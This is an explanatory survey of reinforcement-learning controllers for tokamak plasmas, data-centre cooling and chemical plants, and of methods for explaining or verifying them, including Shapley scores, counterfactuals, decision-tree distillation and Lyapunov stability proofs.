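The designers used the reward to specify what they wanted, without prescribing which coil to use for what. They converted the error in each quantity, such as the plasma current or the distance from a target outline, into a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores so that the worst one counted most. Crossing a limit on coil current or plasma stability ended the training run with a large penalty.

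The team trained the network in a simulator that solved the force-balance equation together with circuit equations for the coils, the vessel and the plasma. About 5,000 copies of the simulator ran in parallel, usually for one to three days. A second, larger network estimated future rewards during training but was not part of the finished controller. No simulator matches a tokamak exactly, so the team varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and current distribution between runs without giving the network those values. They also added noise and delays, and penalised the network for entering conditions that they knew the simulator modelled poorly.

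On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma, and the network took over after 87 milliseconds with no further training. In the first demonstration, it raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 centimetres and brought it back, all within about a second. The typical error was 0.75 centimetres in shape and 0.62 kiloamperes in current, within the goals of 2 centimetres and 5 kiloamperes. Later discharges produced several harder shapes, including two separate plasmas in the same vessel for 200 milliseconds.

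However, some quantities, including the ratio of the plasma's height to its width, settled slightly away from their targets. Proportional control leaves a similar error, and the network likewise acted only on its latest inputs, with no running total of past error. Degrave and colleagues suggest giving the network a memory, but warn that a more powerful network might adapt too closely to the simulator's quirks. They also state that the controller is not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and that a machine that cannot tolerate them needs a separate protective layer. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation, and cut the time needed to learn new tasks to a third or less.

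The designers of this controller knew its aim, because they had written the reward, and they knew the physics and the limits of the coils. They could also explain some of its strategies afterwards. When the reward covered only a steady position and current, the network produced a rounder plasma. A physicist can see immediately that this helps, because a rounder shape removes the vertical instability. But the physics alone cannot explain why a particular coil received a particular voltage at a particular moment, because many combinations of voltages produce the same plasma.

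### Staying away from a tearing instability

Two years later, researchers applied a network to the tearing instability, a problem that physicists understand less well. In this instability, magnetic field lines at certain surfaces inside a tokamak plasma break and reconnect, forming islands that let heat escape. It is a leading cause of disruptions, and predicting it from first principles takes far too long to be useful during a discharge.

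Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, therefore used two networks on DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. They trained the first on records of past discharges to predict the plasma pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. They call it a black box that cannot give the underlying cause of an instability. This predictor then served as the training ground for the second network, the controller, which reads five profiles of the plasma at 33 points each and chooses the total heating power of the particle beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. Its reward was

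R = β if T < k

R = k − T otherwise

where β is the normalised plasma pressure, T the predicted likelihood of tearing and k a threshold. Suppose k is 0.5 and β is 2. The reward is 2 when T is 0.49 and −0.01 when T is 0.51. The controller gains a little from extra pressure and loses nearly everything by crossing the threshold, so it should push the pressure up and stop just short. In a real discharge with k at 0.5 it did roughly that, and the plasma survived to the planned end of its steady phase. A comparable discharge under conventional control had developed a tearing instability at 2.6 seconds and disrupted half a second later.

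The most cautious setting, with k at 0.2, did worse. The controller kept the predicted likelihood very low until a large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds. The predictor gave about 300 milliseconds' warning before the disruption, and the controller tried to cut the beam power, but the power was already at a minimum that operators had set for other reasons. People could explain this failure quite well without reading the network, because the cause was a limit in the machine that was missing from the training simulation.

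All but one of the session's discharges before learned control disrupted. Only two disrupted afterwards, one of them following an unrelated loss of control over the plasma current. This is encouraging but not a fair trial, because the discharges were few and ran in a fixed order, and the "before" group included some in which tearing had begun before the network could take over. The plasma's survival is the independent evidence. The graphs showing the likelihood of tearing safely below the threshold are weaker evidence than they look, since the likelihood comes from the same predictor that trained the controller.

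### Real discharges in 2025 and 2026

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues brought direct magnetic control to DIII-D in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025). Their network, which has about 38,000 weights, turned raw magnetic readings into commands for 18 coils every 250 microseconds. It took over towards the end of discharges to avoid disturbing other people's experiments.

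The first version held the centre of the plasma in place for three seconds, but let the outer edge drift much closer to the wall than intended. The heating was stronger than in the reference discharge, and the network was driving the coils with 15% less total current. In training, the simulated plasma had no added heating and cooled during every run, so the network had trained mostly on low pressures. The team trained new controllers on plasmas whose temperature and density stayed constant within a run but varied widely between runs. In later discharges, one of the new controllers kept the error in shape mostly below 1.2 centimetres, and changes in heating no longer visibly moved the plasma's centre. The new controllers also used different sensors and another reference discharge, so the new training conditions may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the engineers were able to address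 a likely cause by changing the training conditions, without having to find anything in the network's weights.

One large error remained, in the vertical position of the X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself near the exhaust. The X-point was typically off by 4 centimetres vertically and 0.4 centimetres horizontally. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to currents at the plasma's edge, which the training had not controlled.

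Members of the same group then trained a controller to work with broken sensors. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) hid each magnetic sensor from the network with a probability of 30% in every training run, so that it would learn not to depend on any one of them. They note that a network working directly from raw readings does not show which sensors drive its decisions, which matters when engineers are looking for a fault. The controller changed the plasma's shape twice on the real DIII-D. The numerical results come from simulation, where the average shape error was about 2 centimetres for an ordinary target and about 5 centimetres for several extreme ones.

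Other work at DIII-D gives the network a smaller role. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a common framework and five experiments that used it. In one, a network estimates the probability of tearing, and a short set of rules acts on the estimate. When the probability passes 10%, one microwave source turns from its usual task to the surface where the instability starts, and a second follows at 20%. In another, a network detects the strength of a kind of wave in the plasma, and the beam power changes in proportion to the difference between that strength and a target. An operator can follow how these two systems use the network's output, but not how the network produces it. In a third experiment, a trained network chooses the beam and microwave power itself, within fixed limits.

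The framework issues no command when a necessary reading has failed or when two controllers disagree. Rothstein and colleagues admit that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action.

*Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports an experimental demonstration of a similar division of labour on the British tokamak MAST Upgrade. A virtual circuit is a combination of coil currents that changes one feature of the plasma's shape while leaving the others nearly unchanged, like the combined moves in the distillation example. The networks help supply these combinations quickly, and engineers still know what each one is for.

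On EXL-50U, the network only had to keep the plasma at the right height, a much simpler task. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more than ten discharges in which the network took over control. For seven of them, it compares 100 milliseconds of the usual PID control with the next 100 milliseconds under the network. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 millimetres, and the network used less voltage in all seven. The PID controller always went first, so a change in the plasma between the two periods could account for part of the difference. In one discharge, the network's control became visibly worse when the plasma current began to fall, and the plasma drifted and swung.

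In the team's simulations, the network alone accumulated about twice as much time-weighted error as PID control. Adding an integral term, an older engineering method, outside the network cut that error to less than half of PID's. The engineers could therefore fix the leftover error with a method they fully understood, even though they had not written the controller. The network's benefit here is open to question, since PID control was about as accurate on the real machine and people can read it.

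### Results that exist only in simulation

Simulated results in this field are easy to mistake for real ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) list several tokamaks on which others have demonstrated learned magnetic control. One is EXL-50U, but at least one of the papers they cite for it has "simulation environment" in its title. Their own controller, for the Chinese tokamak EAST, is meant for planning discharges offline, and they say it is not accurate enough for the real machine.

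In the simulator, the network starts with a small plasma touching the inner wall, raises its current and density, and detaches it from the wall into a shape with two X-points. Across 1,024 combinations of targets, it achieved the detached shape in 86% of cases and kept it until the end in 58%. For target currents above 300 kiloamperes, it kept the shape until the end in only 28% of cases. Adishchev and colleagues conclude that all target currents below 300 kiloamperes are reliably reachable, which seems generous, since about a quarter of those runs also failed to hold the shape until the end.

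The tests produced a simple rule for predicting when the controller will succeed, which a planner can use without knowing anything about the network. Success is likely if the plasma's target radius in centimetres is greater than 0.204 times the target current in kiloamperes, minus 37.8. That means a radius of more than about 23.5 centimetres at 300 kiloamperes, and more than about 34 at 350.

The same controller behaves in a way that its developers can only partly explain. Just before the plasma leaves the wall, the network stretches it much faster than the targets require, and almost every version they trained did the same. The developers argue that this makes the transition smoother and more stable. The reward's large bonus for reaching the detached shape could also explain the behaviour, because temporary errors in other quantities matter little by comparison. Both explanations could be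 right. Watching the behaviour does not distinguish between them, but training another version with a smaller bonus might.

Google DeepMind plans to use learned control on more powerful machines. Its *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on SPARC, a tokamak that had not yet started running and is intended to produce more fusion power than it takes to sustain the plasma. One project trains controllers to spread the plasma's exhaust heat over the wall. Google DeepMind expects that AI could eventually learn more complex strategies than an engineer would design. Such strategies would presumably also be harder to explain.

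### Testing what a controller responds to

Even if nobody can read a controller, engineers can change its operating conditions one at a time and watch how its commands change. Choi and colleagues did this in November 2026 for a plasma of about ITER's size, but only in simulation. Their results come from one training run.

The controller regulates the thermal energy stored in the plasma, measured in megajoules, and the safety factor near the plasma's edge. The safety factor describes how tightly the magnetic field lines wind around the ring and helps indicate how close the plasma is to instability. The network takes seven numbers as input: the two measurements, their two targets, and the present settings of its three actuators, which are the plasma current, the beam power and the elongation (the ratio of the plasma's height to its width). Every half second it can change each setting by a small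 amount.

The actuators' effects overlap. More current raises the stored energy and lowers the safety factor, while more elongation raises both. Beam power mainly affects the energy. The reward is the product of two scores, one for the stored energy and one for the safety factor. Each score is 1 when there is no error and falls to 0.1 at an error of 200 megajoules for the energy or 2 for the safety factor.

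The network brought both the stored energy and the safety factor within 5% of their targets in 85 of 100 runs. Most of the failed runs had high energy targets and missed only the safety factor. Current and beam power usually finished at their upper limits, so the network could not lower the safety factor by raising the current. Reducing the elongation would also have lowered it, but the plasma would have lost stored energy that the beams could not replace.

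The reward may explain why the network gave up accuracy in the safety factor and not in the energy. The energy score depends on the error divided by 200, and the safety-factor score on the error divided by 2, so the same percentage error is penalized equally in both when the energy target is 100 times the safety-factor target. With a safety factor of 3, that happens at 300 megajoules. For higher energy targets, a 5% error in energy is penalized more than a 5% error in the safety factor, so the reward favored keeping the energy accurate. Engineers could have predicted this trade-off from the reward before training, and could change it by adjusting the two divisors.

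From twelve different initial states, the network reached the same two targets every time, 220 megajoules and a safety factor of 3.0, but with different actuator settings. The final beam power ranged from 13 to 44 megawatts. Random disturbances in the simulation may explain part of this spread, but three actuators controlling two quantities also allow many solutions, so the runs don't give an operator a single correct beam power for these targets.

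All twelve runs ended with the safety factor 2 to 5% below its target. They passed because the allowed error was 5%, which Choi and colleagues describe as a convention of their analysis. With an allowed error of 4%, only six would have passed.

When the energy target jumped from 200 to 300 megajoules, the network first brought the energy to the new target while letting the safety factor drift, then corrected the safety factor. Training had given more weight to earlier rewards, and this order made the combined score recover fastest.

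In the most informative test, the researchers added a false offset to the energy reading without changing the plasma or the targets. The network cut beam power and elongation when the reading was too high, raised both when it was too low, and made larger changes for larger offsets. If it had memorised a recipe for each target, its commands would not have changed. Changing only the reading is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and the result is good evidence that the energy reading causes the commands.

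It also shows how a false reading can make the controller miss its target, which was an energy of 270 megajoules. With 50 megajoules added to the reading, the network brought the reading back to about 273, so the true energy was about 223. With 50 subtracted, the true energy rose to about 318. The true energy missed the target by more than 17% in both runs, but the readings were within 5% of it, so a person watching only the reading and the target would see nothing wrong. The problem isn't specific to neural networks, since a PI controller or a thermostat with a faulty thermometer would make the same error.

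Finally, the researchers ran the trained network on two other versions of the simulated plasma, with a different heat-loss model, edge conditions, density and share of beam power absorbed. The combined error rose from about 3.2% to 5.3% on one version and 4.3% on the other, so the network evidently tolerates some mistakes in its training model. Because all four properties changed at once, the test doesn't show which mistakes it tolerates, or whether two of the changes cancelled each other out.

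These tests show enough about the controller to predict much of its behaviour. It responds to measured energy in the right direction, prioritises energy over the safety factor at high targets, treats every energy reading as correct, and performs poorly when its actuators reach their limits. The tests did not cover some conditions, such as a false safety-factor reading or a slowly drifting sensor, and they sampled only a small part of the possible combinations of the seven inputs. The simulation added no noise to the two measurements and did not model how quickly real coils and beams respond to commands.

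### Cooling systems and chemical plants

Cooling a building is much slower than controlling a plasma, so people often do it by hand. Companies use learned controllers for cooling mainly to save energy.

In 2016, Google began using neural networks to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, and operators applied them. In August 2018, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind announced that the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of many possible combinations of settings, and chose one with low predicted use that satisfied a list of safety limits. It rejected actions whose effects it could not predict confidently. The data centre's ordinary control system checked the chosen settings again, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time. The companies reported energy savings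 of about 12% at first and about 30% after some months. One operator said the system had learned to use cold winter weather to make the water colder than normal. People could make sense of this strategy once they had noticed it, as they could with the rounder plasma on TCV.

DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane, a supplier of building equipment, on live trials at two other sites. Luo and colleagues reported in 2022 that the learned controllers reduced energy use by about 9% and 13%. Those figures are smaller than the data-centre figure and also come from the organisations that built the system. Savings depend on how well each site ran before, so other sites may not save the same amount.

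The best-known trial in chemical production took place in Japan in January and February 2022, when a learned controller from the automation company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a JSR plant for 35 days. Conventional automatic control had not managed this part of the process, so experienced operators had been adjusting the valves themselves. Yokogawa reported that the controller kept the product within its quality standard and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible. In 2023 the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently, and the companies said that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were about 40% lower than under manual control. This comparison doesn't show how the network would perform against a well-designed conventional controller. The operators might accept the system because it took over a tiring job that they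 had been doing by judgment.

In November 2026, the German chemical company Evonik described a more cautious use of AI at its Oxeno business's plants in Marl and Antwerp. Among other things, the system advises on the production of 1-butene, a raw material that is hard to separate from similar molecules. Engineers first built a simulation from physical laws and checked it against operating data. They ran it for more than a million possible conditions, including many that the plants had never experienced, and trained neural networks to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The system recommends to operators how to run the plant, and they make the final decision.

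Evonik says that steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8% in the first applications, and that savings of 9 to 18% may be possible eventually. The savings come largely from running closer to the quality limit, because operators had been keeping a safety margin that used extra energy. Engineers understand that reason well, and they can check an individual recommendation by running the original simulation, which takes hours, while the network takes seconds. A plant that changes slowly can sometimes wait for such a check, but on TCV the next command was due in a ten-thousandth of a second.

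## Methods for explaining a learned controller

Evonik's engineers can rerun their simulation to learn whether a recommendation is good, but not why the network made it. Researchers have built many tools that try to explain a network's choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on controllers trained by reinforcement learning alone. Several of the most popular tools were first built to explain classifiers, such as programs that label images. Unlike a classifier's answer, a controller's command changes the next input it receives.

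### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. For a controller, the players are the readings and the payoff is the command. With n inputs, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, define the value of input i as

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every group C of readings other than i, and v(C) is the command when only the readings in C are known. The formula is equivalent to revealing the readings one at a time, recording how much the command changes when reading i is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

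Take an invented controller for an air compressor. Let p be how far the pressure is below its setpoint and d how far the forecast demand is above normal, each in convenient units. The extra output is

u = 2p + d + 4pd

The last term is an interaction, because low pressure matters more when demand is about to rise. Suppose p and d are both 1, so that u is 7, and treat an unknown reading as 0. If we reveal the pressure first, it adds 2 and the demand then adds 5. In the other order, the demand adds 1 and the pressure adds 6. Averaged over the two orders, pressure contributes 4 and demand contributes 3, which add up to 7.

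A controller with the rule u = 4p + 3d would get the same scores in this state. But if demand returned to normal, this controller would cut the extra output to 4, while the original would cut it to 2. So an operator who knows the scores can't predict the next command. The scores also depend on the value used for an unknown reading. If we treat unknown demand as 1 instead of 0, pressure scores 6 and demand scores 0, although the controller and the state are the same.

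Real controllers have no defined output for a missing reading, so the explanation software has to fill it in. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021) warns that changing each point of a plant's signals separately produces unrealistic or even impossible data, with unknown effects on the scores. Qian and colleagues instead average the command over states that the controller visits and that match the known readings. This avoids impossible states but can give credit to readings that the controller ignores. If two thermometers always agree and the controller uses only one, each gets half the credit, which would mislead an engineer who wants to know which thermometer must not fail.

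### The compressed-air study

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough application of these scores to an industrial controller. The plant supplies compressed air to a tool factory. It has three 30-kilowatt compressors, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off, and about five cubic metres of storage. The baseline was the factory's installed controller, whose logic is proprietary.

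The team recorded the plant every five seconds for about two weeks, used the measurements to set up a simulator based on the ideal gas law, and trained a network entirely in that simulator. The network's inputs are the pressure, the current level of each compressor, and a forecast of demand for the next 5 to 25 seconds. Its reward penalizes electricity costs, pressure above a reference value, and switching the on-off compressor too often. The published reward formula has no penalty for low pressure, so a controller that never ran the compressors would score best. The trained network did run them, so training must have discouraged low pressure in some way that the formula omits.

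On a representative day of recorded demand, the network kept the average pressure lower than the installed controller had, stayed under the 8 bar limit, and used about 4% less energy. The test covered only one day, and the network did not run the real compressors. The saving came from removing unnecessary pressure. Because the installed controller's logic is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether lowering its setpoint would have saved as much.

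The team then explained the network in three steps. First, they probed it with constructed states, much as Choi and colleagues did with their simulated plasma. At each of five fixed pressures, they raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor and recorded the network's commands. At the lower pressures, output rose with demand, smoothly with one compressor and in jumps with three, as when a plant starts its machines one after another. These results are direct evidence about the states tested, but three of the five pressures were above the 8-bar limit, where the plant should not operate. The network also has a memory, so it could respond differently to the same readings after a different history.

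The team next calculated gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each input would change the command, and averaged the results over 800 random states. Pressure had the most influence in every set-up. Because a gradient describes only tiny changes, it may not show that a slightly larger change would start the on-off compressor.

Finally, the team applied SHAP, the standard software for estimating Shapley values, to 120 states. Pressure again ranked first, usually followed by the nearest demand forecast. Low pressure and high forecasts raised output, and the opposite values lowered it. The team found similar patterns in nine single decisions at low, normal and high pressure and demand, and in simulated sequences where one input varied over time. In one set-up with three compressors, however, SHAP ranked the level of one compressor above the nearest forecast, while the gradients ranked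 the forecast above all the compressors.

These SHAP scores explain only the sum of the commands to all the compressors. If the network turned one compressor up and another down by the same amount, the sum would not change, and the scores could not explain the swap. An operator could not use them to find out why the second compressor had started instead of the third.

Bezold and colleagues also applied SHAP to a network after only five rounds of training. SHAP gave the highest score to the level of one compressor and a much lower score to pressure. They conclude that such scores are informative only for a competent controller. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that the scores are informative for a poor controller too, because they correctly showed that this network was relying on the wrong input. The result also shows that SHAP doesn't simply return the ranking that engineers expect.

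### What control-room operators wanted

Bezold and colleagues judged their explanations by whether they were physically plausible. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with their intended users, eight control-room operators at a copper mine and six at a pulp mill. The software forecast copper recovery in the mine's flotation process and, at the mill, Kappa, a measure of pulp quality. It displayed a table scoring each sensor's importance and gave more detail on which past moments had mattered.

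Most of the operators did not understand the table at first glance. It helped them choose which sensors to look at first, but those who knew less about AI often assumed that an important sensor caused the forecast result, so they were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. A past value can be an excellent predictor of the next one even if an operator cannot adjust it. The mine's model also used the day of the month, which made no sense to people who think in terms of flows and reagents.

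Most participants also believed that the software adjusted the important variables itself to improve the result, when it only made forecasts. This mistake is serious in a control room because an operator who thinks the software is handling a problem may wait for it to act.

The operators wanted to plot several sensors together and work out what was affecting what, as they already did when something went wrong. Some wanted an easy way to correct the model and see what their correction had changed. Others said they would trust it less if its forecasts turned out wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that importance scores alone are not enough. They interviewed only 14 people, in a separate room for safety reasons, and nobody had to act on an explanation during an upset.

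The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* describes other displays that the same research programme tried in later rounds. A new dashboard for the flotation process showed sensor trends, similar past situations, an uncertainty band around the forecast, and a choice of models. Operators found the sensor trends more useful than the list of models. Past situations helped them see what had worked before, but plotting old data over new confused some people. Not everyone understood the uncertainty band. The guidebook also recommends letting operators explore, when there is time, how different actions would affect the process.

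### Reasons that lie in the future

A controller often acts to prevent something, and if it succeeds, the thing it prevented never appears in the log. The greenhouse heater came on at 05:30 because the temperature would otherwise have fallen too low by 10:00. Scores for the present readings can show that the forecast mattered, but not that the greenhouse would have become too cold. Showing that requires working out what would have happened under a different command and following the effects through the control loop, since each command changes the readings that determine the next one.

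A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if the controller had acted differently. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that accepts questions about such alternatives in ordinary language. They demonstrated it on a simulated plant in which two pumps feed four connected tanks, and a trained network adjusts the pump voltages to hold the levels of the two lower tanks at their setpoints. A user can ask about particular voltages, a style of control such as "more conservative", or a different rule, such as switching the pumps on and off. The software simulates the alternative and compares it with what the network did.

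After a setpoint change, the level in the first lower tank started moving the wrong way. A user asked why the controller had not spent 200 seconds applying the opposite voltages. In the simulation, doing so immediately stopped the wrong-way movement in that tank but made it worse in the other lower tank, and overall control suffered. This is a good explanation of a move that looks like a mistake. The paper machine's controller similarly let one reading drift to improve another.

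Kim and colleagues can also divide the reward that the controller expects according to what earns it and when:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ r(t, k) ]

Here Q is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s, and k labels the parts of the reward, such as the error in each tank. The factor γ, set at 0.9, makes later rewards count less. Each step lasts 20 seconds, so a reward 200 seconds ahead counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. At the moment in question, the breakdown showed the controller first reducing the error in the second tank and then reducing both.

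All of this requires an accurate simulator of the plant. If the simulator is wrong and the network also learned from it, the explanation will share its mistakes. The choice of alternative also matters. The network beat the alternative in all three counterfactual examples that Kim and colleagues print in full, but those alternatives were fixed voltages, the opposite action and a crude on-off rule. Beating them doesn't show that the network's action was good. An engineer would probably rather compare it with PID control or MPC, but the software is instructed to refuse such requests.

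Language models choose the tool, write code for new rules and turn the results into sentences. Given only descriptions of the tools, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the right one for 96.6% of 90 test questions, and the smallest model tested did so for 85.0%. These figures measure how well the models interpreted the questions, not whether their explanations were correct or useful, and no operators took part. The paper's supplement corrects a small error in the SHAP code. The correction did not change the conclusions, but the language model had written a confidently worded paragraph about the faulty scores that gave readers no way to spot the error.

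### Copying the network into something readable

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes another way to explain a controller in sentences. It first copies the network into a decision tree, which is a set of nested yes-or-no questions about the inputs. A language model then writes an explanation from the tree. In the simplest version of this copying, called distillation, researchers run the network, record its inputs and commands, and fit the tree to the recordings.

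The loop causes trouble here, as it did for the readable models of Yin and colleagues, because the tree's small errors lead it to states that its recordings don't cover. DAgger fixes this by letting the tree run the plant, computing the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reaches, and refitting the tree. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, made about 40,000 small copies of trained networks and found that DAgger worked better than simple copying. With the best methods, copies almost always matched the originals on classic control problems, but on average they performed worse than the originals on simulated robots and Atari games.

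Some copies are short formulas. In the mountain-car problem, a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Kohler and colleagues print a controller that calculates one weighted sum for each possible action and picks the largest. Comparing the sums for left and right gives a simple rule. With x the position and v the velocity, the car prefers right to left when

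39.1v > 1.73x + 0.52

Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, the car pushes right whenever its velocity v is above about −0.009. Since v ranges from −0.07 to 0.07, this threshold is close to zero, so the car roughly pushes in the direction it is already moving. Anyone who has used a swing can understand this and see why it works.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied ten networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 endpoints, or leaves. Higher scores are better, but scores can be compared only within a row.

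| Simulated task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 488 | 500 |
| Mountain car | −102 | −101 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −207 | −174 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 233 | 149 |
| Running robot | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 1,815 | 3,917 |

Pruning then removed branches that the controller did not need. The tree for balancing a pole on a cart shrank to six leaves without losing performance, and a person can read a tree of that size in a minute. On the harder robots, even a tree with a thousand leaves reached only about half the network's score.

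In the spacecraft result, the tree scored much higher than the network it copied, perhaps because it left out some of the network's recurring mistakes. That makes the tree a better controller but a poor explanation of the network, because the two must have behaved differently. Even similar scores wouldn't prove that the two behaved alike. *ORCAID* (2026) also notes that copies of this kind link individual states to actions and reveal little about long-term behaviour.

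A readable form is also not much use if nobody knows what the inputs mean. To apply their method to video games, Qian and colleagues first use another neural network to compress the screen into 16 numbers. A decision tree can then test whether the seventh number is above some threshold, but that number has no known meaning.

### Rudin's argument for simple controllers

If a readable copy performs as well as the network, the copy can control the machine instead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use models simple enough to understand for high-stakes decisions. An explanation added afterwards approximates the network, so it must be wrong somewhere, and if it were right everywhere, it could replace the network. When the readable model controls the machine, an engineer can read and edit the actual rule. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies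 for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports tree programs that matched their original neural networks and that people could edit.

Rudin's argument depends on simple models performing well enough, and in control they often do. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues found short programs that could drive a simulated race car more smoothly than neural networks and transfer more easily to new conditions. Rudin and two colleagues proved in 2022 that a small decision tree can solve a certain class of mazes optimally. Kohler and colleagues reply that a tree controller isn't necessarily interpretable. This is a fair objection, because a person may need less time to read a compact network than a deep tree.

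The results suggest that simple controllers do best when there are few inputs and each one is meaningful. None of the small copies could solve Seaquest, an Atari game represented by 180 numbers. No single form was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of simplicity and performance for landing the spacecraft, and a tree did for the game Pong.

The failures of trees on robots are weaker evidence against Rudin than they appear. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier work by Mania and colleagues, who searched directly for linear controllers and found some that could solve simulated robot tasks. A linear controller for the running robot has 17 inputs and six outputs, so it needs only about a hundred numbers. A tree has to approximate that controller's smooth response in steps, so it may need thousands of leaves and still perform poorly. Control engineers also have good tools for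 analysing linear controllers, as Stein's work on the X-29 showed. A poor result from copying a network into a tree therefore doesn't show that the task needs a neural network, because another kind of simple controller might work.

The compressed-air network looks like a good candidate for replacement by a simple rule. According to its SHAP scores, it responds mostly to pressure and the nearest forecast, and roughly in proportion to each. A rule with two terms, plus some logic for starting the third machine, might save nearly as much energy, but Bezold and colleagues did not test one. The better a short explanation describes a controller's behavior, the more reason there is to try using the explanation as the controller. But the comparisons between simple and neural controllers described here all come from games and simulations, so they don't show whether a short rule could shape the plasma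 in TCV.

### In defence of explaining afterwards

Criticism of after-the-fact explanation rests on evidence as well as principle. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that widely used scoring methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues warned in 2021 of "false hope" in medicine, where people may accept an unreliable explanation because it fits what they already believe. Judging a controller's explanation by whether it looks physically plausible carries the same risk.

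*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximate, but argues that most scientific models are too. An approximation is useful if people know its limits and test what it suggests. In the paper's main example, researchers trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Explanations of the networks highlighted fat cells near the clusters of cells that make insulin. The researchers then measured the distances and found that the fat cells were significantly closer to these clusters in people with the disease. The measurements support this finding whether or not the explanations were faithful to the networks.

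Oh also points out that human experts rationalise their decisions after the fact, and that nobody can rerun an expert's brain with one input changed. Researchers can do this with a network, which is an advantage. Such a test also fits Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that methods designed for a specific question can be much more reliable than general-purpose scores.

The defence works well for engineers. If SHAP suggests that the compressed-air network depends on its demand forecast, they can feed it a wrong forecast in simulation and see what it does. If the score was misleading, they lose only an afternoon. However, Oh limits the argument to scientific discovery and explicitly excludes reinforcement learning. An operator handling an upset can't run that experiment before acting. Kotriwala and colleagues stress that plant operators typically have to respond quickly. In 2021 they knew of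 only one paper on explainable AI that had measured how long people take to understand an explanation.

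## Evidence of safety that does not depend on explanation

An operator can't stop to test an explanation during an upset, but engineers can gather other evidence about a controller before anyone relies on it. Without knowing why the controller sends a particular command, they can prove that it keeps the plant within certain limits, install a simpler controller that takes over near those limits, or run the plant for a long time and count the failures.

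### A proof that ignores the inside of the network

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. The method uses a Lyapunov function, V, which gives every state of the plant a number. V must be zero at the setpoint, positive everywhere else, and falling along every path the plant can take. The energy of a marble in a bowl behaves like this, because friction keeps reducing it until the marble rests at the bottom, whatever route it takes.

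Let x be the amount by which some reading is off its setpoint, u the controller's command, and x′ the rate at which x changes. Suppose the plant is

x′ = x + u

Without control, any deviation multiplies by about 2.7 every second. The simple rule u = −3x would correct it. Suppose a neural network supplies u instead, and all anyone knows about the network is that its command is always within 0.5|x| of −3x. Write u = −3x + e, where e is the network's departure from the simple rule. With V = x²,

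V′ = 2x(x + u) = −4x² + 2xe ≤ −4x² + x² = −3x²

So V falls at a rate of at least 3x², and a deviation of 10 shrinks below 1 in about a second and a half. This short proof applies to every network that stays in the band, whether it has fifty weights or fifty million, so it doesn't explain anything about a particular network.

The proof does depend on the plant. If the plant is x′ = ax + u, the same steps give V′ ≤ (2a − 5)x², a bound that is negative only when a is below 2.5. At a = 2.6, a network that always commanded −2.5x would still be in the band, but the deviation would grow by about 10% a second. Another network in the band that always commanded −3x would still bring the plant back. So when the proof no longer holds, a network may still control the plant, but nobody has shown that it will.

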